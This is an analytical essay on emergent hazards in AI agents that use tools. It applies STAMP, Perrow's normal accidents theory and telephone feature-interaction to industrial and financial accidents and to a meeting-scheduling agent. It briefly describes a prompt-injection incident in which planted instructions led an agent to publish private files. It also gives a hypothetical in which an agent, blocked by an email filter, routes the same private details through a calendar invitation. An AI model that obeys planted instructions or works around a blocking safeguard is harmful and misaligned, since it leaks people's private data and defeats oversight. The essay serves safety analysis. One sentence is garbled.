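# Emergent hazards in connected AI systems and their analysis with STAMP

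## AI connected to other software, and hazards that no single part causes

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The other software might send email, query a database, run code or pass a message to a second AI agent. These connections make a model far more useful, but they also create emergent hazards, which safety engineers know from aircraft and chemical plants. With an emergent hazard, people can get hurt even when every part does what its makers built it to do.

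Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old. These tools assume that accidents come from parts that fail. Her own model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), instead explains accidents by inadequate control over how a whole system behaves. Engineers use two methods based on STAMP, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards before an accident and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to explain an accident afterwards. Aviation, defence and the car industry already use STPA widely, but applying it to AI agents is much newer. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted its steps to a small office assistant that reschedules meetings.

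### How an AI agent uses tools

Without tools, a language model can only give advice. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) calls the user the model's hands, because the model lists the steps and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email.

A tool is software that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and inputs. The program around the model reads the request, runs the tool and adds whatever the tool returns to the model's context, which is the text the model will read next. The context also holds the user's instructions, the exchange so far and the results of earlier calls.

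Clubic's *Le MCP, c'est quoi ?* describes an agent asked to prepare tomorrow's meeting using the latest minutes and the client's file. The agent looks the meeting up in the calendar, searches for the matching files, opens them and writes a summary. The model chooses each tool call after reading the result of the previous one, whereas in ordinary software a programmer would have fixed the order. Doshi and colleagues point out that this matters for safety because tool results usually go into one shared context, so any single result can influence everything the model does afterwards.

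Developers used to build each connection between a model and a service separately, so n models and m services could need n × m pieces of connecting code. If both sides support one common standard, the number falls towards n + m. ITmedia's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* works through this idealised calculation. For ten models and a hundred services, it gives 110 pieces of code instead of 1,000. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become the common standard. The AI company Anthropic published it in November 2024 and gave it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025.

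The architecture page of the Model Context Protocol describes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the model and keeps the conversation. A server is a program that offers tools, and the host creates one client to talk to each server. The designers wanted servers to be easy to build and combine, but they didn't want any server to read the whole conversation or "see into" another server. They made the host responsible for whatever passes between servers. This is sensible for privacy, but it also means that the developer of a calendar server cannot know whether the same host will also connect to an email sender, a payment system or a code runner. The tools interact only through the host, largely through the model's context.

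Adoption has been quick. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the standard's July version, reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main development kits. By late November, Anthropic put the figure above 700 million and counted more than 10,000 connectors for its model Claude, according to ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？*. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The number of connectors matters more for safety, because 10,000 connectors make about 50 million possible pairs, too many for anyone to test them all.

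During a task, the context serves as the agent's memory. Developers can also have an agent save notes to a file or database and load them in a later task, so something it read on Monday can affect what it does on Friday. The July version of MCP relies more on the context because it removed the session, which servers had used to keep track of earlier calls. A server that needs continuity now issues a handle, a short identifier that the model copies into its next call. The announcement recommends this arrangement because the model can carry the handle from one tool to another. The only link between two tools may then be a string of characters in the context, which the model could drop or pass to the wrong tool.

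For larger jobs, developers often put several AI agents under an orchestrating program, which may also be an agent. The orchestrator splits the job, gives each piece to an agent with its own loop and tools, and combines the results. Two or more agents that exchange messages or act on the same resources form a multi-agent system. In practice, tools and agents have become harder to tell apart, because a tool that one agent calls may be a second agent with its own tools. As ITmedia describes the November release, an MCP server can run an entire agent loop in the background while Claude does other work and collects the result later.

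### Loss, hazard and emergent property

The STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) starts with losses, which it defines as outcomes that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as injury, pollution, a failed mission or leaked data. An accident is an event that causes a loss. The handbook mostly uses the term "loss" because industries disagree about whether to say "accident", "mishap" or "adverse event".

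A hazard is "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the environment. The definition separates what designers can control from what they cannot. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or the distance to the nearest city, so the hazard is the release of radioactive material. A release is still a hazard on a calm day in an empty region, even though it might harm nobody. The definition also excludes states that a system needs to do its job. An aircraft in flight could crash, but flight is not a hazard, because preventing it would mean not building aircraft.

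For an office agent, one loss might be the exposure of someone's medical details. The matching hazard would be that an outgoing message contains medical details that the recipient has no right to know. Whether the recipient opens the message or cares about its contents depends on the environment.

Systems theorists call safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises when parts interact and does not belong to any single part. Fire, for example, occurs only when an ignition source, fuel and oxygen combine. Similarly, whether a valve is safe depends on the plant it is used in and the equipment around it.

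An emergent hazard is one that comes from interactions among parts and that nobody can find by examining each part alone. Leveson and Thomas give an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Drivers switch their engines off on board, so the ferry's movement triggered the device. On arrival the rental cars would not start, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks came. An inspector who examined the device and the ferry separately would have found no fault in either.

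According to the handbook, examining parts one at a time works well when each part operates independently and behaves the same alone as in the whole, when there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and when interactions can be studied in pairs and the results added up. Weight meets these conditions, so a machine can be weighed piece by piece. An AI agent violates nearly all of them because of how it is built. It runs in a feedback loop, and what the model does with the email tool depends on what the calendar tool returned three steps earlier.

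### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a part, or a system, does what its specification says. People often treat it as a measure of safety, and a little arithmetic shows where that goes wrong. Write W for the event that every part meets its specification. Then

P(hazard) = P(hazard | W) × P(W) + P(hazard | not W) × P(not W)

Suppose that a system needs three independent parts and each works 99% of the time. The probability that all three work, P(W), is 0.99 cubed, or about 97%. An analyst who assumes that accidents come only from failures sets the first term to zero and concludes that the hazard can arise at most about 3% of the time. If the parts can produce the hazard while all of them work, the first term is not zero and the 3% limit does not account for it. More reliable parts do not reduce this risk, because they raise P(W), which gives the first term more weight.

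The meeting assistant described by Doshi and colleagues is an example of a system that is reliable but unsafe. It has three tools, which list calendar events, change an event and send email. It is meant to resolve calendar conflicts and tell the people affected. A user enters an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, tomorrow from twelve to one, which conflicts with a work meeting with a colleague called Bob that starts at twelve. The agent offers to move the meeting to three, the user agrees, and the agent emails the colleagues, including details of the appointment in the message. The calendar returned the right event and the email arrived, so a more reliable email tool would not have prevented the leak.

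If a filter on outgoing mail wrongly blocks a harmless notice, the agent has failed at its job and is unreliable, but it is safe because no private details have leaked. However, a system is safe only relative to a list of losses, so an analyst can make almost any system look safe by leaving a loss off the list. When Doshi and colleagues considered the interests of everyone involved, they also counted late news of a changed meeting as a loss to the other attendees. Under that longer list, the blocked notice causes a small loss.

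Many developers add a second model to screen an agent's actions. Doshi and colleagues accept that such screens catch more problems, but they classify this as only a gain in reliability, because a persistent attacker may need to get past the screen just once.

### Failures, chains and attacks

In a component failure, unlike an emergent hazard, a part stops meeting its specification. When a valve sticks, for example, the remedy is a better valve or a spare.

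One failure can also lead directly to another. In the textbook example that Leveson and Thomas use, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes the metal, which weakens until the tank ruptures under its operating pressure. An engineer can stop this sequence at any step, for instance by using thicker metal, and could find the danger by inspecting the tank alone.

A common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that the designers had counted on separately, is harder to classify. In 2013 two lithium-ion aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, although the manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in ten million flight hours. The aircraft had a system that opened valves to clear smoke from such an event, but the same battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered the valves, so the system could not clear the smoke effectively. Unlike the ferry case,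 this accident began with a broken part. But the smoke system's dependence on the battery is an interaction, and a review of either one alone would have missed it. The categories overlap here, so it seems better not to force the case into one of them.

In a deliberate attack, by contrast, somebody intends the loss. Doshi and colleagues cite an incident on GitHub, the code-hosting service, in which planted instructions caused an agent to read private files and publish their contents. The attacker exploited two useful abilities the agent already had, reading private files and writing public ones. Leveson says that STPA covers intentional and unintentional causes alike, because analysts use it to find the ways a system can reach a loss. The calendar leak shows why this is reasonable, since private information reached the wrong people there without an attack.

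### The Shell Moerdijk explosion

On 3 June 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Leveson analyzed the accident in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, using the Dutch Safety Board's report, for a European Union benchmarking exercise in 2016 and 2017. She returned to it in 2026.

The plant makes styrene monomer and propylene oxide, which are used in plastics and many other products. Workers had just replaced the catalyst pellets in one unit and were restarting it by circulating a liquid, ethylbenzene, over the pellets and heating it. The pellets had to stay wet so that the liquid could carry heat away. But the flow of nitrogen that helped to spread the liquid was too low, and the flow of ethylbenzene into the second reactor became unstable, dropping to almost nothing twice in the last hour. Dry patches formed, where the ethylbenzene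 reacted with barium chromate in the pellets and heat built up. As the temperature rose, a further reaction with copper oxide began to release gas. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots.

The gas should have left through an outlet to the flare, a tower that burns off waste gas. Around the same time, the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its permitted maximum. Liquid must not enter the flare, so an automatic protection system closed the outlet, which also trapped the gas. The heating continued, and pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. The reactor burst, and a separation vessel exploded twenty seconds later. Debris landed 800 metres away, and the pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people working opposite the unit.

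Leveson found that no physical control failed until the vessels gave way. The protection system was meant to keep liquid out of the flare, and it did. The outlet was meant to let gas through, and it could have done so had it been open. The relief devices had the capacity their designers gave them, which was too small for such a rapid pressure rise. Each met its own specification. The explosion required a high liquid level and a build-up of gas at the same time, along with a device whose response to the liquid level made the gas build-up worse. In terms of its equipment, the Moerdijk accident fits both parts of the definition.

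The operators' actions fit this description less clearly. They turned up the heat when it was already too high, and they did not use the manual trip switches. Leveson explains that they had no training in starting up the unit, and that the control software, which its engineers had set up for normal running, gave them little or no help during a restart. Alarms and pressure swings seemed normal to them at that stage, and the work instructions did not treat the nitrogen flow as critical. Calling the operators' actions component failures requires saying what an operator's specification is. If it is the written instructions, the operators largely followed them, and the instructions were wrong.

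### Whether this is only bad design

A sceptical engineer will object that all these accidents are design failures. Somebody should have noticed that closing the outlet would trap gas, and somebody should have told the rental company about ferries. On this view, if the requirements were wrong, the solution is to write better ones, and calling the accidents "emergent" only obscures their cause.

Leveson accepts most of the premise. She writes that the protection devices at Moerdijk did their job "but the design was flawed", and her earlier analysis remarks that the closing of the outlet "seems like a predictable design flaw". She holds that most losses involving software come from errors in the requirements. Leveson and Thomas give the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its software shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs signalled a touchdown, but the sensors also gave false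 signals whenever the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but the software's requirements did not include it, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface.

She and the sceptic disagree about where the flaw is. Moerdijk had one requirement to keep liquid out of the flare and another to let gas escape. Both are correct, and a reviewer could check the first against the protection system and the second against the outlet, and approve each. The flaw is in the relation between them, and someone would find it only by asking what happens to the gas when the liquid is high. The advice to write better requirements is good, but it doesn't explain how to find the missing one. To do that, an engineer needs a way to examine the whole system.

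This reply seems right to me-less readers and sceptics alike only up to a point.

This holds for the flare outlet and less well for the catalyst. Tests had once shown that the pellets did not react with ethylbenzene. The pellets' composition then changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests, even though the change had led to similar incidents at other Shell sites. The sceptic is right about this part of the accident, because one laboratory test of the new pellets in hot ethylbenzene might have exposed the danger, and nobody would have needed systems theory to think of it.

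People can still be responsible for an accident when no part has broken. In 2019 a Dutch court fined Shell 2.5 million euros over the explosion and a separate breach of emissions limits (Meijer, 2019, *Dutch Court Orders Shell to Pay $2.8 mln Fine*). The court held that the company had not done enough to prevent the explosion.

### The weak sense of "emergent"

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that one cannot deduce or explain from the behaviour of its single components. The Moerdijk accident fits this definition if it means that one can explain the behaviour from the components and their connections, but not from each component alone. The definition would exclude Moerdijk if it ruled out any explanation in terms of parts, because Leveson explains the accident step by step from valves, liquid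 levels and chemistry.

Safety engineering needs that weaker sense. An emergent hazard is hard to foresee from the parts but can be explained once somebody has put them together. If such hazards were inexplicable in principle, no method could find them in advance. How hard they are to foresee depends on the system. The sociologist Charles Perrow tied it to how intricately the parts interact and how little slack there is between them. It also depends on the observer, since people elsewhere in Shell had already encountered the reaction that surprised the operators at Moerdijk.

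It is harder to tell whether an AI agent has failed than whether a valve has, because machine-learning components lack explicit specifications, as Doshi and colleagues note. When the model in the calendar example told the colleagues about the appointment, it was following its instructions to notify people of changes. One could still count the leak as a component failure, since a competent assistant would have known better and a better model would leak less often. But the rule that Doshi and colleagues eventually wrote, that no email may contain details private from its recipient, covers what flows from the calendar to the email tool, so it could not have come from the specification of either tool.

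## Interactive complexity and tight coupling

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its cooling, and over half of its core melted. Charles Perrow wrote a paper on the organisational side of the accident for the President's Commission, and later developed a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999). He argued that if a system's parts interact in ways nobody can follow (interactive complexity), and disturbances spread too fast for anyone to stop (tight coupling), serious accidents will eventually happen, however careful the staff are. Several writers have since applied this theory to AI. Critics such as Leveson accept that the two properties are dangerous but dispute that they make accidents inevitable.

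### The Three Mile Island accident

*Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for an Ohio University course, describes how the accident unfolded. One loop of water carried heat from the core to a second loop, where the water became steam and drove the turbine. The accident began when pumps in the second loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, as they should have, but they were pumping against valves that a maintenance crew had closed two days before. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have alerted the operators, who took eight minutes to discover the problem.

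The reactor shut itself down, which stops the chain reaction but not the heat from radioactive decay. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened, then stuck open after it received a signal to close. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal had been sent, so the valve appeared to be shut. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons, a third of the coolant.

All four failures (the pumps, the blocked valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light) occurred within thirteen seconds. The operators then made the accident worse by following their training. Injection pumps were flooding the core with cold water. A surge tank, which needs a cushion of steam to absorb shocks, appeared from the instruments to be about to fill up, so the operators cut back the injection to protect it. Perrow's later encyclopaedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, describes the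 indications they relied on as correct but misleading. About two hours into the accident, a newcomer to the control room worked out enough of what was happening to save the rest of the core.

According to the entry, three of the four failures had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone.

### The two dimensions

Perrow calls an interaction linear if it belongs to the expected sequence of production, or if people can at least anticipate it. A crane operator who watches a cable snap above a boiler knows what will happen next. An interaction is complex if the designers never intended it, or intended it and forgot about it, and operators cannot see or quickly understand it. Complex interactions tend to arise where unrelated parts sit close together, several parts depend on the same thing, the system has feedback loops, or instruments measure something only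 indirectly.

Perrow's example of closeness is the oil tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The wreck happened to gash the hull where a cargo tank met the pump room, and this opened a path from the cargo to the engines that nobody had designed. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded.

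According to Perrow, linear interactions predominate in every system, but complex interactions are more common in the systems he calls complex. This kind of complexity has little to do with how advanced or how large a system is. He classes the making of fighter aircraft as linear, although it is far from simple, and universities as complex.

The steps of a tightly coupled process must happen without delay and in a fixed order. There is only one way to reach the goal, and little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. When something goes wrong, the staff depend mostly on recovery aids the designers thought of in advance, whereas in a loosely coupled system they can often improvise.

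Perrow's chart places industries on both dimensions. A few of its entries are enough to show the pattern:

| | More linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expects system accidents in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled, but its interactions are mostly linear, so engineers can understand a failure and still be unable to stop it. Universities are complex and often produce surprises, but their loose coupling leaves room to adapt, for example by having another teacher take a class. An industry's coupling can also change, as it did in air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once separation rules and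 narrow routes were technically feasible.

### What counts as a system accident

Perrow defines a system accident as one in which several failures interact in a way nobody could have anticipated. He contrasts it with the far more common component failure accident, which people could have prevented. He deliberately keeps the class of system accidents very small. His encyclopaedia entry excludes Bhopal, Challenger, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes in all four and the accidents were "clearly avoidable".

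Many readers have missed this. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) held that these same disasters had borne out Perrow's warnings perfectly. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, present Chernobyl as the kind of accident he had described. The difference matters because Perrow wanted society to abandon, shrink or completely redesign some technologies. Only accidents that trying harder could not have prevented support that conclusion, while those that better management would have prevented are arguments for better management.

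Perrow's definition of a system accident also differs from that of an emergent hazard, which needs no failed part. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow concentrated on accidents that begin with failures. This difference is smaller than it seems, because Perrow counts faults in design, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment as failures, as well as faults in equipment. By that standard, the outlet at Moerdijk was a design failure. Perrow would probably still have excluded Moerdijk, because a system accident must be unexpected and the reaction that caused this one had already occurred at other Shell sites. A hazard can still be emergent if someone already knows about it.

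### The argument applied to AI tools

Applied to AI agents and their tools, the argument has three premises:

1. Connected AI tools are interactively complex.
2. They are tightly coupled.
3. Any system that is both will eventually have system accidents.

Maas (2018) made a similar argument in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, before language models could call tools. He concluded that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

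Maas argues that AI systems are interactively complex because they are opaque. Nobody can formally prove how a large neural network will behave, and when a system that contains one fails, it may be unclear whether the fault lay in a sensor, the training data or a hostile input. He adds that operators may not recognise near misses, so they lose the warnings that other industries learn from. Bianchi and colleagues also point to complexity, citing the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3.

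An agent's connections are better evidence of interactive complexity than its parameter count, because Perrow did not mean the number of parts. A network could be impossible to interpret and still have one input, one output and nothing else connected to it. An agent's shared context is a common dependency, and the agent runs in a feedback loop. It also has only indirect information, because it reads a tool's report about the world and cannot inspect the world itself. The Three Mile Island operators had the same problem with their indicator light. A tool's "message accepted" response may mean only that the message has joined a queue.

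Bianchi and colleagues make a stronger point when they compare older translation software with newer systems. The older software worked in separate steps, and developers could check the output of each one. Newer systems use a single network for the whole job, which removes those checkpoints. Tool calls restore some of them. An agent's log shows each request and result in order, whereas nobody could see inside the Three Mile Island core. The log may make an agent's accident fairly easy for an investigator to follow afterwards, but it is less useful to an operator who has to understand the accident as it happens.

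The first premise seems right for agents with several tools but doubtful for a model that only looks things up in one database.

The second premise, tight coupling, is weaker. Maas argues that AI systems may interact and act faster than older technologies, which makes errors hard to stop in time. But five years later, Bianchi and colleagues called the systems of their day "not tightly coupled" because few developers fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change, and it has. An early sign was children using a home voice assistant with access to a credit card to order toys without their parents knowing.

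A system can be connected and fast without being tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. The meeting assistant from the previous section is loosely coupled for most of its run. It could wait an hour before sending its email without causing damage, do its steps in another order, or leave a note for the user instead. It acts quickly because its developers want it to, and they could slow it down.

Coupling tightens when the agent takes an irreversible action, such as sending an email, or when outside events determine how fast it must act. Maas expects the worst problems in military, cyber and trading systems, where anyone who pauses loses to a faster rival. He treats court sentencing as an exception. Biased software can do real harm there, but its output takes effect only when people act on it, and they usually have time to look for errors.

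Shared software can also be tightly coupled without any AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how a badly formatted update to a widely used security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Perrow would call this a component failure that spread, much like a dam burst. Many agents that depend on one model or connector could go wrong together in the same way.

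So the second premise is true of some deployments and false of others. The developer usually decides which, and that is rather good news.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, accept Perrow's third premise and add that giving AI a larger role makes a system harder to understand. They reviewed 92 entries in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in eight. This suggests that most were accidents, but it does not show how many came from unforeseen interactions and how many from a single bad model.

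Kroll and colleagues raise a more awkward problem for the theory by arguing that the hazards behind famous disasters were mostly well known beforehand, and that organisations failed to act on them because of money, schedules and internal politics. Engineers had warned against launching Challenger in the cold, for example. If AI accidents follow this pattern, few will be system accidents in Perrow's sense. Perrow also thought that most accidents were preventable, so this does not refute him, but a company should not be able to call an accident "normal" until somebody has checked whether its staff had warned about it.

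### Loosening the coupling

Developers choose much of the coupling in a system, so they can reduce it. For example, a queue can hold an agent's actions for a while before other software carries them out, which gives people time to notice a run of strange requests. However, this delay sometimes means the agent's information is out of date when the action is carried out. An agent might choose a meeting room that is free at nine, but somebody else has taken it by the time the booking leaves the queue at ten. The agent has to check again just before acting, or the queue will create a new hazard.

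An approval step requires a person to agree before an action goes ahead. Bianchi and colleagues suggest this for cars that drivers could command through a language model, with an on-screen prompt to confirm the operation. This works while requests are few. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions an hour and a careful check takes 30 seconds. Each hour's actions would then need 100 minutes of checking, so the reviewer must either hold up the work or stop checking carefully. Maas cites American Patriot air defence units that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 after operators trusted the system's identifications and authorised the shots. He warns that a person in this position may serve mainly to take the blame. Approval therefore seems worth reserving for the few actions that are hard to undo.

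Developers can also make more actions reversible. An agent can save a draft instead of sending it, move a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it, or hold a payment for a day. This suits agents well because they can keep working, and a person can correct mistakes later. However, it requires extra storage and software, and it cannot help once information has reached the wrong reader.

Maas would also like organisations to run different kinds of AI system side by side, so that one flaw does not affect all of them at once. Organisations would then have to learn and maintain several systems. Perrow's entry describes a similar trade-off in the nuclear industry, where Canadian reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than the American designs but far less efficient.

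### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets are a useful test case for applying the theory to software, because automated traders had been acting on one another's output for years before language models could use tools. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash that September.

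In their account, a large investor wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the investor's program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

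An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Meanwhile, many firms' systems had paused or withdrawn from the market for individual shares, and buyers had become scarce. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' values shortly before, with some shares trading at a penny and others at $100,000.

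In the regulators' account, the crash closely fits both of Perrow's dimensions. The selling program reacted to a signal that its own sales had helped create, and the crash unfolded faster than a person could have worked out why. The five-second halt is the nearest thing here to a test of decoupling. That little slack seems to have been enough to break the loop, although nobody can know what would have happened without it.

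Critics have disputed the 2010 report's account of the cause. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, replied that the large order made up only 1.3% of that day's volume in the contract, and less than 9% of the volume during the period when it was executed. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the program had mostly waited for buyers and had not pushed the price down. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with trying to move the price by placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. The report had not identified him, and people still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

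His part in the crash makes it a less pure example of a normal accident, because he was cheating. But although the exchange had an electronic record of every order, the authorities were still adding causes five years later. That supports the claim about complexity better than any count of parameters. Logs of AI agents, even complete ones, may likewise not be enough for people to agree on what caused an accident.

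### Safeguards that add complexity

Perrow was particularly worried about the usual remedy of adding a backup or an alarm. He drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that redundant components were engineers' main defence against failures and also the main source of the trouble. A backup is another part that can break, affect neighbouring parts, or give operators another reading to misinterpret. Dulac and colleagues give an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

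Maas expects the same of AI systems that monitor their own performance or shut down when something crosses a set limit. Such devices may fail silently or react in unplanned ways, and people who trust them may take more risks. Suppose a developer adds a second model to screen an agent's outgoing email for private details. The filter correctly blocks a message, but the agent reads that it was blocked and, still trying to finish its task, puts the same text into a calendar invitation. The developer had not thought to screen invitations, so the private details get out.

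This argument applies to safeguards that add something to a system. Dulac and colleagues reply that redundancy and protection systems are among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe, and that many better methods simplify the design. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or separate two processes that don't need to interact. For the meeting assistant, a developer could stop the email tool from receiving appointment titles, which would leave less to screen.

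### High-reliability organisations

The best-known objection to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grids and nuclear plants, which were dangerous workplaces but seemed to have very few accidents. If such places could run safely for decades, perhaps accidents were not inevitable.

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises what the researchers thought these organisations did right. Staff study every near miss and treat a period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. The organisations employ people with different training so that somebody will question the obvious explanation. A small group always monitors the whole system. Teams practise improvising, and anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations.

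Dietterich concludes that organisations should use AI in dangerous work only if they can reach this standard. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, where it caught 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about nine alarms in ten were wrong. Dietterich thinks a force with time to check each alarm could manage that safely, but a lone officer with a body camera, facing somebody who may be armed, could not. In Perrow's terms, the officer has no slack. Dietterich also proposes that AI systems monitor their human teams for overconfidence and halt operations when they detect it, which looks like the kind of added safeguard that worried Perrow.

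Dulac and colleagues reject the original objection, arguing that the organisations studied were neither very complex nor tightly coupled, so their safety could not count against the theory. Air traffic control keeps aircraft far apart and divides the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay a landing or send a plane elsewhere. The high-reliability researchers themselves described people who knew almost everything technical about their work, which hardly fits Perrow's definition of complexity. Nobody at a company that runs AI agents can claim to know the model that well.

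The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories more directly by applying each to accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow's entry, Sagan found high reliability theory wanting. Training was often ineffective, and organisations protected their own interests and sometimes drew the wrong lessons from accidents. His cases are a hard test for high reliability theory because few organisations have had stronger reasons to be careful. But the weapons system had no accidental nuclear explosion in those years, and supporters of either theory can cite that as evidence.

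### Whether accidents are inevitable

Part of the claim of inevitability is just arithmetic. If each run of a system has a small, fixed and independent chance p of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

which approaches certainty as n grows, for any p above zero. With a risk of one in a million per run, the chance of an accident reaches 63% after a million runs. An agent that performs ten tasks a day would need about 274 years to get there, and a service that performs 10,000 a day would need 100 days. "Inevitable" therefore tells a developer very little until somebody estimates p and n. Williams and Yampolskiy quote a similar complaint from Shrivastava and colleagues, who wrote that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident is likely to come long after the system has closed.

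Perrow anticipated the complaint about the word "normal". He wrote that it describes a characteristic of the system, not how often accidents happen, and that it is normal to die although people do it only once. That answers the complaint, but a theory that doesn't address frequency is much less useful to someone who has to decide whether to switch a system on.

In practice the accident risk p also changes over time, and Shrivastava and colleagues use this to try to reconcile high reliability theory with Perrow's theory. A careful organisation keeps the risk low for years. Its good record then makes people complacent, and they drift from the written procedures because shortcuts work. The system has in effect become more loosely coupled than its designers intended, so nobody is ready if an emergency demands close coordination. On this account, high reliability theory describes the years of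 safe operation, and Perrow's theory describes how they end. The account is plausible, but it could explain almost any safety record after the fact.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins complains that Perrow's two dimensions are too vague to measure, so nobody can say in advance which systems belong in the dangerous cell. The complaint is fair. Perrow answers that both are matters of degree, but he placed the industries on his chart by judgement, as Bianchi and colleagues did when they added dots for current AI and future models. The dimensions can still be useful for comparing two designs. Most engineers would agree that an agent that saves drafts is more loosely coupled than one that sends them, even if nobody could quantify the difference.

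In the most damaging objection, Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow reached his pessimistic conclusion because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered, and that an analyst can often block a whole class of accidents without predicting each one. Shipbuilders, for example, fit lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship. The first point is slightly unfair to Perrow, who also recommended redesigning systems to be more linear and less tightly coupled, and gave air traffic control as an example. He claims that accidents will happen if a system stays both complex and tightly coupled. He and his critics therefore agree on a good deal, but they still disagree about how often companies will accept the slower and simpler design. Dulac and colleagues admit that engineers alone cannot settle this, since it depends on how much risk people will accept for the sake of other goals.

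The conditional version is the one worth keeping for AI agents. It gives developers reason to look for shared dependencies, indirect readings and irreversible actions, but no procedure for finding the particular interaction that will hurt someone. Leveson tries to supply that procedure with STAMP, a rival account.

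## Hazards from combining tools around one AI agent

Telephone companies had trouble with unplanned interactions between features long before language models could use tools. From the 1960s, computer-controlled switches let them add features such as call forwarding and voice mail to the basic service, and customers chose the ones they wanted. Features that worked well alone sometimes caused problems when combined. Engineers called this the feature interaction problem, and it is probably the closest precedent for the hazards of giving an AI agent a set of tools.

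### Feature interaction in telephone software

Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines a feature interaction as any way in which features modify or influence another feature in defining how the whole system behaves. In one of her examples, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, and Carol blocks all calls from Alice. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature sends the call to Carol and replaces Alice's number with Bob's, because Bob is responsible for that leg of the call. Carol's phone rings because the blocking feature doesn't block calls from Bob's number.

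Neither feature has failed, and each would pass a test on its own. But call blocking works only if the number attached to a call belongs to the caller, which is no longer true when the call is forwarded.

Zave stresses that many interactions are good, and complains that most of the research literature treats them all as bad. For example, a doctor who phones patients from home can have their phones display his professional number. If a patient later calls that number, another feature finds the doctor wherever he is. Similarly, a meeting assistant is useful only because information from the calendar reaches the email tool, so a developer cannot solve the problem by isolating every tool.

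### Combinations that the model chooses

Telephone engineers could specify how features should combine before anyone made a call. For example, Zave describes a rule for busy lines in which each feature has a priority and only the highest-priority feature that applies will act. With an AI agent, the model chooses which tools to combine while it runs, so the same request might lead to different tool calls at different times.

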